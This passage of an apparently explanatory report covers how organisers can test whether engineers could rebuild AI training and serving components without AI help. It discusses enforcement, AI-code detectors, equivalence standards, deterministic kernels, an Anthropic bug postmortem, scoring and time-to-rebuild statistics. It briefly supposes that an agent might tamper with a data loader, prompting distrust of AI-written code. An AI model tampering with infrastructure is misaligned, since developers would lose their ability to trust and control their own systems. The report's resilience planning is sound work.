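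Web search is harder to allow because search engines now put AI-written answers above their results, so an engineer with an open browser can break the rules by accident. Even with those answers turned off, the results still include AI-written pages, which is a problem only if the ban covers more than live assistants. For stricter tests, organisers can provide offline manuals and a copy of Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, archived before AI answers became common.

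Some experiments restrict what people can do on screen. *ChatGPT, what am I missing?* (2026), a study of how people prepare for negotiations, blocked copying and pasting during tasks and ended a session after three attempts to take a screenshot. Programmers need to copy and paste, so a rebuild test should log pastes instead, as the same study did when participants wrote their answers. If 300 lines appear at once and match nothing on the machine, organisers should ask where they came from.

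Screen recordings can help settle such questions. METR's researchers sorted developers' recorded activity into 27 categories, which also showed how the developers spent their time. People may object to constant recording. *Developers' Experience with Generative AI* (2025) describes a study of 22 employees of the software company SAP. To protect personal and company data, researchers recorded screens, keyboards and mice only on a study laptop during controlled sessions. Using a separate machine for the rebuild would allow recording to be limited in the same way.

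Organisers should decide beforehand which breaches would void a result. One glance at an AI answer shouldn't void three weeks of work, but the participant should report it.

### Why records and detectors miss AI code

A company that wants to exclude AI-written code first has to find it. Bodkin and colleagues looked for coding agents' accounts, branch names that agents use, and markers in commit messages. This method misses inline suggestions and code that a person pastes from a chatbot. OpenAI's Codex command-line tool leaves no trackable marker by default, and squash merging, which combines several changes into one, can erase the markers that other tools leave. Finding no AI use in early 2024 therefore doesn't show that the code was free of it, because people were already using autocomplete and chatbots.

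A company could log every edit its agents make, but the log wouldn't identify AI code written before logging began. Automatic detectors can't reliably identify that code either. *From Tokens to Files* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested a detector that compares how likely each token would be in AI-written and human-written code. At a setting that wrongly flagged 1% of human files, the best version caught an average of 48.4% of files with AI involvement. It did much worse when AI had filled gaps in a person's file than when AI had written the whole file.

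Suppose a tool has 1,000 files and AI helped write 300 of them. At those rates, the detector would flag about 145 of the 300, along with seven files written without AI. Removing every flagged file would leave about 155 files with AI code.

A detector's flag is also poor evidence of cheating. If an honest team submits 200 files and the detector has an independent 1% chance of wrongly flagging each one, the chance of at least one false alarm is 87%. The false alarm rate seems fairly stable, since Xu and colleagues measured between 0.55% and 0.81% on 19,445 files from projects that began before 2022. Organisers could use a flag as a reason to check the recording, but not as proof.

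Detectors may also fail on code from models they weren't built for. Djire (2026), in *Code Detectors Have a Half-Life*, found that two dedicated detectors labelled almost everything as AI-written, including the human code. GPT-5-mini did far better when simply asked who wrote the code, but telling it which features to examine made it less accurate. The test was small, with 18 programming problems, and used mostly old code generators. Deliberate disguise is a bigger problem. *Droid* (2025) reports that most existing detectors were almost unusable on AI code altered to look human.

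Detectors for ordinary text are no safer for sorting documentation. *Assessing the Prevalence of AI-assisted Cheating in Programming Courses* (2025) cites a 2023 test of 14 such detectors, which found them "neither accurate nor reliable". Newer detectors may be better, but *Whitespaces Don't Lie* (2026) notes that those trained on one family of models may fail on another. Organisers would do better to rely on dates and access logs.

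### Example: a checkpointing service

Suppose organisers remove the service that saves and restores training runs. To save a run, the service copies each chip's share of the weights and the optimiser's running averages into ordinary memory, so training can continue while it writes them to storage. It marks the checkpoint complete only when every piece has been stored. After a crash, it finds the newest complete checkpoint, divides it among the machines now available and sets where the data loader resumes.

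Checkpoint files can be large. The biggest Olmo 3 model has 32 billion weights. If a checkpoint stores each weight and its two running averages as four-byte numbers, it takes up 384 gigabytes, or 375 megabytes for each of the 1,024 chips used in most of the training.

Other programs may also need to read the checkpoints. Ettinger and colleagues averaged the weights from four checkpoints saved 1,000 steps apart to monitor the model's progress during training. The specification should therefore list every program that reads the checkpoints and state how fast the service must save and restore them.

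The table shows what the team would have if organisers barred only live assistants, and what it would have if they allowed only software from before 2022.

| On the desk | No live assistant | Only software from before 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the service | Specification, plus any AI-written design notes | Specification that a person wrote unaided |
| Surrounding code | The company's current training code | A small training program that people wrote for the old libraries |
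| Main library | Current PyTorch, with its tools for saving a model across many machines | PyTorch 1.10, which lacks those tools |
| Chips | The company's current chips | NVIDIA A100s or older |
| Reference material | Offline manuals and saved web pages, including AI-written ones | Manuals, books and a Stack Overflow archive from 2021 |
| Code editor | Current version, with AI features removed | A version from 2021 |

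A pass with the current tools is good evidence that the company could replace the service if its AI assistants became unavailable, even if the team mostly adapted PyTorch's checkpointing tools.

With the older software, the team has to write more of the service, including the code that divides a checkpoint among machines. A pass would show more programming skill, but the result might not work with the company's current training code. A failure would be hard to interpret, because the engineers might know how to build the service but have forgotten how the 2021 libraries work. Most developers would learn more by keeping the current tools and giving a second team the same task without the AI-written notes.

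## When does a rebuilt component count as equivalent to the original?

Before a team starts rebuilding a checkpointing service, organisers have to decide how closely the new version must match the old one. They may reject a service that works well if their standard is too strict, or accept one that loses data if it is too loose. They can choose from five standards.

| Standard | The rebuild passes if | Where it makes sense |
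|---|---|---|
| Identical bits | It returns exactly what the original returns for the same input | Tokenizer, rules for removing duplicates, saved and restored checkpoints |
| Numerical tolerance | Its numbers differ from the original's by no more than rounding can explain | Kernels, model and optimiser code, communication between chips |
| Same behaviour on tests | It does what the original does in a hidden set of situations | Data loader, job scheduling, reinforcement learning environments and graders, evaluation, monitoring |
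| Same speed and cost | It does the same work with about as many chips in about the same time | Kernels, communication between chips, data loader, inference engine |
| Same quality of model | A model trained or served with it performs as well as before, within normal variation | Data pipelines that use AI, a whole training stack, a whole inference engine |

Most components have to meet more than one of these criteria. For example, a kernel has to be accurate and fast, and a checkpointing service has to return exactly the numbers it saved and behave properly when a machine crashes.

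### Why identical bits are hard to get

Chips store numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. Suppose a chip keeps three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it gets 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding a second 4 gives the same result. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, then 1,008, which rounds to 1,010.

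A kernel splits a long sum among the chip's cores, and the fastest way to split it depends on how many requests the engine is handling at once. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, identifies this as the main reason that a model can give different answers to the same question even when it always picks the most probable token. The company sent a Qwen3 model the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses matched for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

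When the lab switched to kernels that add in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test on a smaller model, a batch of requests took 42 seconds with these kernels and 26 without them. Engineers have since reduced this slowdown. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the deterministic modes of two public inference engines took up to 10.3 times as long per token as their standard modes. The paper's system keeps the fast kernels and fixes only the settings that would otherwise change with the batch, so it takes 1.04 to 1.17 times as long. The Chinese developer DeepSeek built determinism into its whole stack, and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes the overhead as minimal.

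A rebuilt engine can give the same answer every time without ever matching the original's. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports identical results when the researchers kept the chip model, software, number format and number of chips per model the same. A rebuild changes the software by definition. To get the same bits, the team would have to add numbers in the same order as the original, as DeepSeek did when it checked new kernels against handwritten ones. Organisers would have to put that order in the specification, which would reveal much of the design.

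Some number formats may avoid this problem. *CertiSum* (2026) describes training with four-bit numbers in which the sums are exact, so their order doesn't matter, and the results match bit for bit on AMD and NVIDIA chips. Two teams could write different kernels and still get identical results, provided they grouped the numbers in the same way when converting them to four bits. Most existing components don't work like this, so organisers should usually require identical bits only where the component copies, counts or looks things up.

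Reinforcement learning is a partial exception. In Thinking Machines Lab's experiment, the model's reward collapsed partway through training when the inference engine's results did not match the training code's and the update rule did not correct for the mismatch. Training went smoothly when the results matched exactly or when the lab added a correction. If a team rebuilds both components, organisers could therefore require them to match each other rather than the originals.

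### How large a difference is rounding?

If organisers allow a numerical tolerance, a fixed limit such as 1% would be too strict for some parts of a network and too loose for others, because rounding errors build up from layer to layer.

Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *TTrace*, run a trusted program twice, the second time with the inputs changed by about as much as rounding would change them. The difference between the two runs at each point in the network shows how far rounding alone can move the numbers there, and they use it to set the limit. They measure the difference as the relative error, ‖A − B‖ / ‖A‖, where A and B are the arrays from the two runs and ‖A‖ is the square root of the sum of the squares of A's entries. They then run the program being checked on the original inputs and flag any array that differs from the trusted program's by more than the limit.

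This method found 11 known bugs and three new ones in Megatron-LM, a public training library. It needs only one training step, whereas one of the bugs took 4,000 steps, or more than six hours, to shift the training error by 3%. A test that only compared training curves for an hour would have missed that bug.

In a rebuild test, the original can serve as the trusted program against which the new version is checked. Organisers can also give each part of the new version the same inputs that the corresponding part of the original received, so that an error in one part doesn't make every later part look wrong. If the original contains a bug, though, this method will penalise a team whose version is correct, so someone should investigate each mismatch before calling it a failure.

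Comparing the network's numbers will not catch faults elsewhere in the stack. *torchtest2* (2026) examines 18 silent training errors from an earlier collection and finds that a tool that tests only the model could not catch 15 of them, including faults in data loading, the compiler and communication between chips. For such components, organisers need to test behaviour, for example by stopping a run halfway, restarting it and checking which documents it reads next.

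### What a slow rebuild costs

Developers often measure training speed as model FLOP utilisation, the share of the chips' peak arithmetic that goes into training the model. (A FLOP is a single operation, such as an addition or a multiplication.) For each token, training takes about six operations per parameter, another name for a weight: two to make the prediction and about four to work out the corrections. This gives

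utilisation ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens per second ÷ peak throughput of all the chips.

Suppose a model with 8 billion parameters is trained on 64 chips, each with a peak of 989 trillion operations per second (989 teraFLOP/s). At 40% utilisation, the chips process about 527,000 tokens per second. If the team's version works correctly but processes only 369,000, utilisation falls to 28% and each token takes 43% more chip time. Training on a trillion tokens would then take 31 days instead of 22.

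Whether a rebuilt component is good enough depends on why the developer is running the test. A company that has lost its training code would probably accept a 43% higher bill for a month, but that would not be acceptable if the company wanted to know whether its engineers can match AI-written kernels. Organisers should use the same model and sequence length for both versions, because the formula leaves out part of the arithmetic in attention, and the omitted part grows with the length of the text.

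Utilisation is less helpful for serving, where chips often spend more time waiting for data from memory than calculating. Organisers can instead replay the same traffic through the original and rebuilt engines and compare the cost per token and the delay users would see.

Accuracy and speed can also conflict. *DASH* (2026) reports that the deterministic mode of one common attention kernel can cut throughput by up to 37.9%. If testers check accuracy in a deterministic mode but measure speed in the normal one, the accuracy check will miss any fault that appears only in the normal mode, which is the one users run.

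### Three bugs that evaluations missed

To compare model quality, organisers could train a small model several times with the original component and several times with the rebuilt one. One run of each isn't enough, because *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) points out that two runs that differ only in effects as small as rounding can produce meaningfully different models. Suppose benchmark scores typically vary by half a point (one standard deviation) from run to run. With four runs of each version, a true loss of less than about 0.7 points would be hard to tell from chance.

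Quality is also hard to monitor once a model is in use. Anthropic serves its Claude models on three types of chip and aims for the same quality on all of them. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) explains how three bugs made some answers worse for weeks.

On 5 August 2025, a routing error began sending some Claude Sonnet 4 requests, initially 0.8% of them, to servers set up for much longer texts. A routine change to how Anthropic distributed traffic made the problem worse on 29 August, and two days later it affected 16% of requests in the worst hour. Because follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, some users got many bad answers while others noticed nothing. Anthropic began deploying a fix on 4 September, 30 days after the error began, and finished deploying it on every platform in the middle of the month.

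A second fault came from a wrong setting on servers that use Google's TPU chips. From 25 August, the model occasionally produced tokens that made no sense in context, such as Thai characters in an English answer or obvious syntax errors in code. Anthropic reversed the change on 2 September.

The third goes back to December 2024, when engineers found that the sampling code sometimes dropped the most probable token and added a workaround. In late August they fixed what they thought was the cause and removed the workaround, which had also been hiding a compiler bug. The bug made a fast routine for finding the most probable tokens sometimes return completely wrong results, but only for certain batch sizes and model configurations. The same code gave correct results on ordinary processors, and the bug could appear or disappear depending on whether debugging tools were on. Anthropic reversed the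 change for Claude Haiku 3.5 on 4 September and for Opus 3 on 12 September.

Anthropic's evaluations missed these problems partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, and partly because the evaluations were too noisy. Suppose a model normally gets 90% of 1,319 questions right, and a bug ruins 0.8% of its answers. Its score would fall by about 0.7 percentage points, less than the test's standard error of 0.8 points. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong, and the symptoms varied between platforms.

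Acceptance tests for a rebuilt serving stack should check each component directly as well as the quality of the answers. To test a router, organisers can log which server received each request. If 0.8% of requests go to the wrong server, logging 373 gives a 95% chance of catching at least one. On Google's cloud platform, where misrouting affected fewer than 0.0004% of requests, they would have needed to log at least about 750,000. To test a sampler, they can compare the tokens it chooses with the results of a slow, exact calculation. They should do this on the production chips, at every batch size the engine uses, with debugging tools off.

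A specification can also miss details like the December workaround. Engineers who had the code in front of them removed the workaround because it looked unnecessary, so a team working from a written description would very likely leave it out too. Organisers should write a test for each past incident in the original system.

### Checks that measured the wrong thing

Acceptance tests can have bugs too. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (Ferris and Bonilla, 2026) describes a healthcare platform that coding agents built for a woman with no formal training in software engineering. She couldn't review the code line by line, so she relied on tests, monitors and other agents.

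Several of her backup monitors checked that backup steps had run, but not that a usable backup existed. One audit stopped running without reporting a failure. Another report calculated its pass rate only from checks that returned a result, so if ten of 100 checks had crashed and the rest had passed, it would have shown 100%. The most harmful monitor classified long-running jobs as failed and repeatedly attempted repairs, which disrupted the service.

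Ferris and Bonilla reconstructed this single case from two interviews and six months of project records, but organisers of a rebuild test could easily make the same mistakes. A test that looks for a checkpoint file on disk has the same flaw as the backup monitors. Organisers should delete the running job, restore it from the file and compare every number. They should also count a missing result as a failure until someone explains it.

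The operator checked her tests by deliberately recreating a fault and seeing whether the test failed. Organisers can do this with a copy of the original component before the exercise begins. They should also run the unaltered original through the tests several times. If it sometimes fails, the tests are too strict or too unstable to use on a rebuild.

### Pass-or-fail gates and weighted scores

Once organisers have trustworthy tests, they have to decide how the results determine whether a rebuilt component counts as equivalent. They can require it to pass every test, or they can give points for each test and add them up.

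*ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) counts a rebuilt program as equivalent only if it passes every hidden test. AI agents received 200 working programs with their documentation but no source code, and had to build copies that behaved in the same way. The tests compared each copy's behavior with the original's, so agents could use any design or programming language. None of the nine models tested in May 2026 passed every test for any program, although the best passed at least 95% of the tests for 3% of the programs. The share of tests passed separates near misses from hopeless attempts, which the all-or-nothing standard cannot do, but Yang, Lieret and colleagues warn against reading much into it because even one failure can mean that a program has a fundamental flaw.

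A weighted score gives credit for partial success, as does the rubric in PaperBench, a benchmark for reproducing machine learning papers. *SWE-Recreation* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses one to grade copies of real websites and Android apps. An AI agent explores an app by looking at the screen and clicking or typing, then builds its own version. The benchmark has 54 apps and 1,446 hidden requirements, each a task such as creating an item and finding it again on another page. Another model, GPT-6 Astra, tries each task on the copy and awards 1 point if it works fully, 0.5 if it works partly, 0.25 for a placeholder and 0 if it is broken.

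The best of five agent systems compared on 42 of the apps used the Kimi K3 model and scored 0.530. It fully reproduced only 22.9% of the requirements, so more than half of its score came from partial work and placeholders. Each system tried each app once. Four experts checked 20 of the judge's decisions and agreed with more than 95% of them, which is encouraging, though the sample is small.

These results are for AI agents and don't show how well people would do, but organisers could borrow parts of the design. Teams never see the checklist, and for websites a written list of exclusions keeps the judge from penalising them for features that nobody could reproduce on one machine. A copy gets full credit for saving something only if what it saved is still there after a restart. The design also gives credit for placeholders, which would be a mistake in a rebuild test, because a restore button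 that does nothing is useless in an outage.

Suppose organisers score a rebuilt checkpointing service as follows, with invented weights.

| Requirement | Weight | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Saves all weights and running averages | 25 | 25 |
| Lets training continue during a save | 20 | 20 |
| Saves and restores fast enough | 20 | 20 |
| Restores a run onto a different number of machines | 15 | 15 |
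| Restores the data loader's position | 10 | 10 |
| Marks a checkpoint complete only when every piece is in storage | 10 | 5 |
| Total | 100 | 95 |

The service gets half marks for the last requirement because it labels checkpoints correctly as long as nothing goes wrong during a save. But if a machine crashes halfway through, the service labels the unfinished checkpoint as complete. If it has also deleted the previous checkpoint to save space, the company loses the run. A service that scored 80 because it was too slow would be much safer to use.

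With any weighted score, a rebuild that has a fatal fault can still pass by earning enough points elsewhere, unless the weight is so large that the fault alone fails the rebuild. Organisers should therefore list the few faults that would make the component unusable, and require a rebuild to avoid all of them. For the checkpointing service, the list might include restoring wrong numbers, accepting an unfinished checkpoint and taking longer to save than the interval between saves. They can use a weighted score for everything else, mainly to compare teams or to see how far an unsuccessful team got.

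The list of gates should stay short because a sound rebuild can fail any of them by accident. If it has a 2% chance of failing each of 50 independent gates, it will fail at least one 64% of the time.

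## How should rebuilding time be measured?

Organisers stop the clock when a rebuilt component meets its fidelity criterion, and the elapsed hours are the time to reconstitute. Taking 170 hours could be excellent for one component and too slow to be useful for another, depending on how long the company can manage without it. Disaster recovery planners already have measures for this, but those measures assume a backup exists.

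### Targets for restoring a system

*Contingency Planning Guide for Federal Information Systems* (Swanson, Bowen and colleagues, 2010) defines three such measures for US government agencies. One, the maximum tolerable downtime, is the longest disruption that the owner of a piece of work, such as processing invoices, will accept. Another, the recovery time objective, is the longest that one part of the system can be down without unacceptably harming the other parts or the work. It normally has to be shorter than the maximum tolerable downtime, because staff need time to catch up once the system is back.

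The recovery point objective limits data loss by setting how far back the restored copy may go. If a training run saves a checkpoint every three hours, a crash can erase up to three hours of training, so the run can't meet a recovery point objective of one hour. Similarly, a developer that returns to code from before suspected tampering has to check or redo everything added since.

Mean time to repair describes past failures, not the downtime an organisation can accept. IBM's *What is mean time to repair (MTTR)?* describes it as the average time from a failure until the system is fully working again, including the time people take to notice the problem and find its cause. The clock in a rebuild test starts later, when the team receives its specification. Recovery in a real emergency would take longer than the time measured in the test, because someone would first have to notice the loss,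 decide to rebuild and find a team.

A more serious difference is that ordinary recovery plans assume staff know what to do. Swanson and colleagues' sample plan for systems of moderate importance assumes that backups are intact and that key staff have trained for their roles. Its instructions should let a skilled technician restore the system "without intimate system knowledge". In one sample procedure, staff look up a tape's number in a log book, fetch the tape, load it and tell the team leader when the file is back, without ever having to work out what the file was for.

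A rebuilding team has no usable backup, and working out what the component did may take longer than writing a new one. A company might restore its serving kernels from a backup in an hour but need weeks to rewrite them, so a good record of restoring backups is no evidence that it could rebuild anything. If the company has an intact copy that it trusts, it should use it. The time to reconstitute matters when the copy is missing or the company has reason to distrust it.

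### Where the hours go

Organisers should divide the total rebuilding time into phases, because a developer can't see from the total alone how to get faster. The table uses invented figures for a team of four that rebuilds a checkpointing service in 170 hours.

| Phase | What the team does | Elapsed hours | Person-hours | Hours waiting for computers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orientation | Reads the specification and gets the surrounding code to run | 14 | 24 | 1 |
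| Understanding | Works out what the service has to do, including anything the specification leaves out | 50 | 84 | 4 |
| Building | Designs and writes the new service | 52 | 96 | 3 |
| Checking | Tests it, fixes faults and submits it for the acceptance tests | 30 | 44 | 12 |
| Scaling up | Runs it on more machines and fixes what breaks | 24 | 32 | 18 |
| Total | | 170 | 280 | 38 |

Elapsed time shows whether the company would be working again soon enough. It should include nights and weekends, because an outage continues when staff go home. Organisers need to say whether they mean calendar hours or working hours, since 200 calendar hours is a little over eight days and 200 working hours is five weeks.

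Person-hours measure how much staff time the company would have to take from other projects, but organisers can't divide them by team size to get elapsed time. The 280 person-hours in the example equal seven weeks of work for one engineer. One engineer might not finish in seven weeks, though, and 28 engineers would almost certainly not finish in ten hours.

The last column counts only hours when the whole team was waiting for a job to finish or for chips to become free. Reserving chips could save at most 38 hours, mostly in checking and scaling up. It would barely reduce the 50 hours spent on understanding, but better documentation might. If building took most of the time instead, the engineers might be out of practice.

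Real teams won't go through the phases in order. A failed test may show that they misunderstood what the service does and send them back to the specification. Organisers should use screen recordings or short hourly notes to record what people are doing, as well as the date each phase supposedly ended. If a submission passes, the clock should stop when the team submitted it, so that slow marking doesn't add a day to the result.

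### Why averages mislead

Mean time to repair began in factories, where the same part of a production line broke repeatedly and took about as long to fix each time. *Comparing Apples and Volkswagens* (Nash) contrasts this with software, where one outage may have little in common with the next. Nash founded the Verica Open Incident Database (VOID), which collects public reports of software failures. According to InfoQ, 53% of the incidents in VOID's 2021 report were over within two hours. A few incidents last for days and pull the average up, even if they aren't serious. *Rethinking Reliability* (Nash, 2022) mentions a 116-hour incident at the video company Wistia that was only an update to some logs.

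In *Incident Metrics in SRE* (site reliability engineering, the work of keeping online services running), Google engineer Davidovič tested whether average incident duration would reveal an improvement. He used data on real incidents, including 798, 350 and 2,186 from three unnamed companies, according to *The Scary Truth About Incident Metrics* (Nash, 2022). He split the incidents randomly into two groups, shortened every incident in one group by 10% and compared the averages, then repeated this many times. If the average were a reliable measure, it would nearly always have been about 10% lower in the shortened group.

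Nash repeated the experiment with about 7,000 incidents from nine or ten companies. In about a third of the runs, the group with the shortened incidents had the longer average. In other runs, the improvement looked much bigger than it was.

Averages can also change by chance. *MTTR* (2024), a post on the blog Surfing Complexity, simulates 12 months of incidents, drawing 25 durations a month from the same distribution. The monthly average starts below five minutes, jumps to about 12 in the third month, gradually falls, then rises sharply in the last month. A manager would probably look for the causes of the two bad months and take credit for the improvement between them.

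Nash concludes that companies should stop using the average and study individual incidents in depth. Jeli, which sells software for such studies, sponsored the VOID's second report, according to Verica, the company behind the database. That is a reason for some caution about the recommendation, but the simulations don't depend on it and are easy to repeat.

*Measuring Incident Duration* keeps the duration data but replaces the usual average with the geometric mean, the nth root of n durations multiplied together, so that a few very long incidents have less effect. In its simulations, the median incident lasted about 70 minutes. With 100 incidents before a 10% improvement and 100 after it, a standard statistical test detected the change only 8% of the time. Detecting it reliably took about 4,000 incidents in each group, or 80 years of data for a company with 100 incidents a year. When the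 improvement was 50%, the test detected it 97% of the time with 100 incidents in each group.

Durations are therefore useful for spotting very large changes, or for comparisons that pool incidents from many companies. O'Reilly's *Using Incident Metrics to Improve SRE at Scale* describes how Microsoft uses incident metrics to decide where to invest in the reliability of Azure, a cloud service far larger than most.

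Some of the criticism applies less to rebuild tests. Nash points out that people often disagree about when an incident began or ended, whereas the organisers of a test define both in advance. Several teams rebuilding the same component also resemble the factory more than a year of unrelated outages does. But a developer will have very few results. If rebuild times vary as much as the durations of the simulated incidents, comparing six teams this year with six next year would detect a halving of the true time only about one time in seven.

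Averaging rebuilding times across components would be misleading, because a year in which the developer tested a data loader would look better than a year in which it tested kernels. A longer rebuilding time also doesn't mean that a component is more important. Nash found no meaningful correlation between how long incidents lasted and how severe companies considered them.

An average also hides how much of the harm comes from the longest outages. In an example from Brooker (2026), in *Meet Alice. Alice is impatient*, half of all outages end within 30 minutes and one in 100 lasts more than ten hours. The average outage lasts just over an hour, but Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services, says customers experience a mean of around six. Long outages catch more people, so someone who tries the service at a random moment of downtime has probably landed in an unusually long one. If X is the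 length of an outage and E means the average, the outage that person meets has an average length of

E[X²] / E[X],

which is about six hours here. Brooker's own formula has a 2 in the denominator and gives the average time that the person still has to wait, about three hours.

Brooker also objects to leaving the longest outages out of an average, because they matter most to users. Organisers of a rebuild test would leave out the longest rebuilds in the same way if they averaged only the times of teams that finished.

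### Teams that run out of time

Suppose six teams each have 240 hours to rebuild the same component. Four finish, after 90, 130, 170 and 210 hours, and two are still working when time runs out. The four that finish take 150 hours on average, but that figure leaves out the two slowest teams.

Recording the other two teams as 240 hours raises the average to 180, which is still too low because both needed more than 240 hours. Their attempts are censored, meaning they give only a lower bound on the completion time.

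The Kaplan–Meier method, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a study, can include them. Each time a team finishes, organisers multiply the share of teams still unfinished by

1 − (teams that finish at that time ÷ teams still working just before it).

| Hours | Teams still working just before | Estimated share unfinished afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 6 | 83% |
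| 130 | 5 | 67% |
| 170 | 4 | 50% |
| 210 | 3 | 33% |

The median is the first time by which at least half the teams have finished, which here is 170 hours. The time by which 80% of teams would finish is unknown, since only 67% had finished when the exercise ended. Organisers should report it as "more than 240 hours" rather than extrapolating the curve.

If the company's recovery time objective is 200 hours, the most useful result is that three of the six teams met it. Six teams are too few to estimate the success rate precisely, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 12% to 88%.

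In this example, organisers could have found the median just by counting teams. They need the formula when a team has to stop early. Suppose one of the two unfinished teams left after 100 hours because its engineers had to deal with a real outage. That team would count among those still working at 90 hours but not at 130, and the estimated share finishing within 200 hours would rise from 50% to 58%.

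This adjustment is fair only if the reason for stopping had nothing to do with the team's progress. If a manager withdrew the team because it was making no progress, the method would treat it as no worse than the teams that carried on, so organisers should count it as a failure to meet the objective. They should also record the reason for each withdrawal at the time, before anyone knows how it will affect the result. The machine learning researcher Edward Raff has used survival analysis, which includes the Kaplan–Meier method, to study attempts to reproduce published papers.

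### Setting the objective and the time limit

A developer should base its objective on how long it could safely do without a trusted, working version of the component. It may be able to keep running the faulty version for a while, freeze the system or shut it down, and each option has a different time limit.

A slow data loader could stay in use for months, but if the developer suspects that an agent has tampered with it, the developer may not want to run it for another hour. The developer could instead freeze the system by going back to the last version it trusts and allowing no further changes. That works until a security flaw or a new type of chip makes a change unavoidable. Shutting down is safest when nobody trusts a component, but the developer immediately starts losing research time or customers. OpenAI's September pause stopped reinforcement learning for 11 days. The company could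 evidently tolerate a stop of that length, but the pause doesn't show how much longer it could have lasted.

Suppose a developer decides that a training run can stay stopped for at most 14 days, or 336 hours. It allows 24 hours to notice the loss and assemble a team, 72 hours to repeat the lost training, and 40 hours in case something goes wrong. That leaves 200 hours for the rebuild, which is its recovery time objective.

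Swanson and colleagues also want planners to consider cost, because faster recovery is usually more expensive. They plot the cost of an outage and the cost of recovery against the length of the disruption, and call the point where the curves cross the optimum. But total cost is lowest where shortening the disruption by another hour would cost as much as it saves, and that may not be where the curves cross. A limit that exists for safety should come first, and cost should only decide how far below it to aim.

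The objective should be based on how long the company can survive without the component, not on the times that teams achieve. Raising it from 200 hours to 210 would let a fourth team pass, but the company could not survive any longer without the component. Two engineers at the monitoring company Datadog, de Vesine and Luck, warn that measures such as mean time to repair create perverse incentives when managers use them to judge success. For example, a department may prefer to test easy components if it knows its rebuild times will affect its budget.

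If teams miss the objective, the developer should change its preparations instead. It could write better documentation, train more people or keep an older version ready to run. For some systems, even a very good team will be too slow. US government systems that support essential functions must be running again within 12 hours, and a company whose customers depend on its model might choose a similar limit. None of the six teams came close to 12 hours. A company with that limit needs a substitute it can switch to immediately, such as a public inference engine. Its objective for the rebuild then depends on how long it can afford to run the substitute.

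The time limit for the exercise should be longer than the objective. With a limit of 200 hours, organisers could not have distinguished the fourth team, which was only ten hours late, from two others that were at least 40 hours late. A longer limit also makes organisers more likely to observe the median, which they would have missed with a limit of 160 hours. They should fix the limit before the test starts, because extending it for a team that seems close to finishing would make the teams' results hard to compare.

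## How long do people take to reproduce published machine learning results?

Reproducing a machine learning paper without the original code requires writing a program from a description, much like an unassisted rebuild test. Researchers have published the outcomes of a few hundred such attempts. The reported times are less precise than the success rates, and participants in one study could use AI.

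### One man and 255 papers

In *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research*, Raff (2019) reports on 255 papers he tried to implement between 2012 and 2017, mostly for a software library he was writing. He used standard public libraries, but he excluded a paper if he had seen its authors' code before succeeding. A paper counted as reproduced if his own program confirmed at least 75% of its claims. For claims about large speed-ups, the right order of magnitude was enough, so a 300-fold speed-up could confirm a claim of 700-fold. He reproduced 162 of the papers, or 63.5%.

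He recorded 26 features of each paper and found that ten were related to whether he could reproduce it. The table shows how many papers he reproduced in contrasting groups for six of these features.

| Feature | Higher success | Lower success |
|---|---|---|
| Times he had to read the paper | Once: 45 of 45 | Six or more: 14 of 75 (19%) |
| Length of the program | Up to 500 lines: 82 of 103 (80%) | More than 1,500 lines: 30 of 64 (47%) |
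| Settings chosen before training, such as the learning rate | Given: 138 of 192 (72%) | Missing: 21 of 55 (38%) |
| Outline of the algorithm (pseudocode) | Close to real code: 14 of 17 (82%) | Terse steps: 23 of 57 (40%) |
| Main emphasis | Experiments: 66 of 80 (83%) | Theory: 31 of 84 (37%) |
| Computers needed | Consumer graphics chip: 24 of 29 (83%) | Cluster: 0 of 10 |

The first row is partly circular. He counted readings until he thought he had implemented the whole algorithm, so the count goes up when the work goes badly.

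Of the 79 papers with no pseudocode, 58 were reproduced, a much higher rate than for papers whose pseudocode listed terse steps. Raff suggests that authors who leave out pseudocode explain the method properly in some other way, while terse steps keep sending the reader back to other parts of the paper. A specification for a rebuild should probably explain each step in full, even if that makes it long.

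The cluster result is the most worrying one for a frontier developer, because most of a training stack runs on clusters. Raff had access to a cluster but failed to reproduce any of the ten papers that needed one. He wonders whether the software for spreading work across machines was too immature, or whether authors leave out details of how they organised their clusters. The sample is small, though, and with a true success rate of 26% he would still have failed on all ten papers about one time in 20.

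Raff also sent questions about 50 papers to their authors. He reproduced 22 of the 26 papers whose authors replied, and only one of the 24 whose authors didn't. He probably wrote mostly when he was stuck, since he reproduced 46% of these 50 papers and 68% of the rest. He acknowledges that the replies may have supplied missing details or just encouraged him to keep trying. Authors may also be more willing to answer questions about methods that work.

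The result of a rebuild test could therefore depend on whether the team can question the original engineers. Organisers should decide this beforehand. If they allow questions, they should have every one logged, because each probably indicates a gap in the specification.

Raff did not record why attempts failed. Looking back, he blamed ambiguous notation, missing steps, equations whose derivatives he had to work out himself, and "minor" unstated details that made a big difference to the results. He rarely suspected that a paper's results were false.

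One person made all of these attempts, so the results reflect his strengths. He reproduced 27 of 28 papers on deep learning but none of the six on Bayesian methods, and he says he is not an expert in every topic. His success rate had no clear relationship with the year of the attempt. Six years of practice may not have helped him much, or he may have moved on to harder papers as he improved.

### Days on the calendar

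*Research Reproducibility as a Survival Analysis* (Raff, 2020) estimates how long Raff took to reproduce papers, using start dates from his reference manager and finish dates from his code's version history. He could do this for 90 of the 162 papers he had reproduced. The median time was 53.5 days, but the mean was 218.8 days because some papers took years. His longest successful effort lasted four and a half years.

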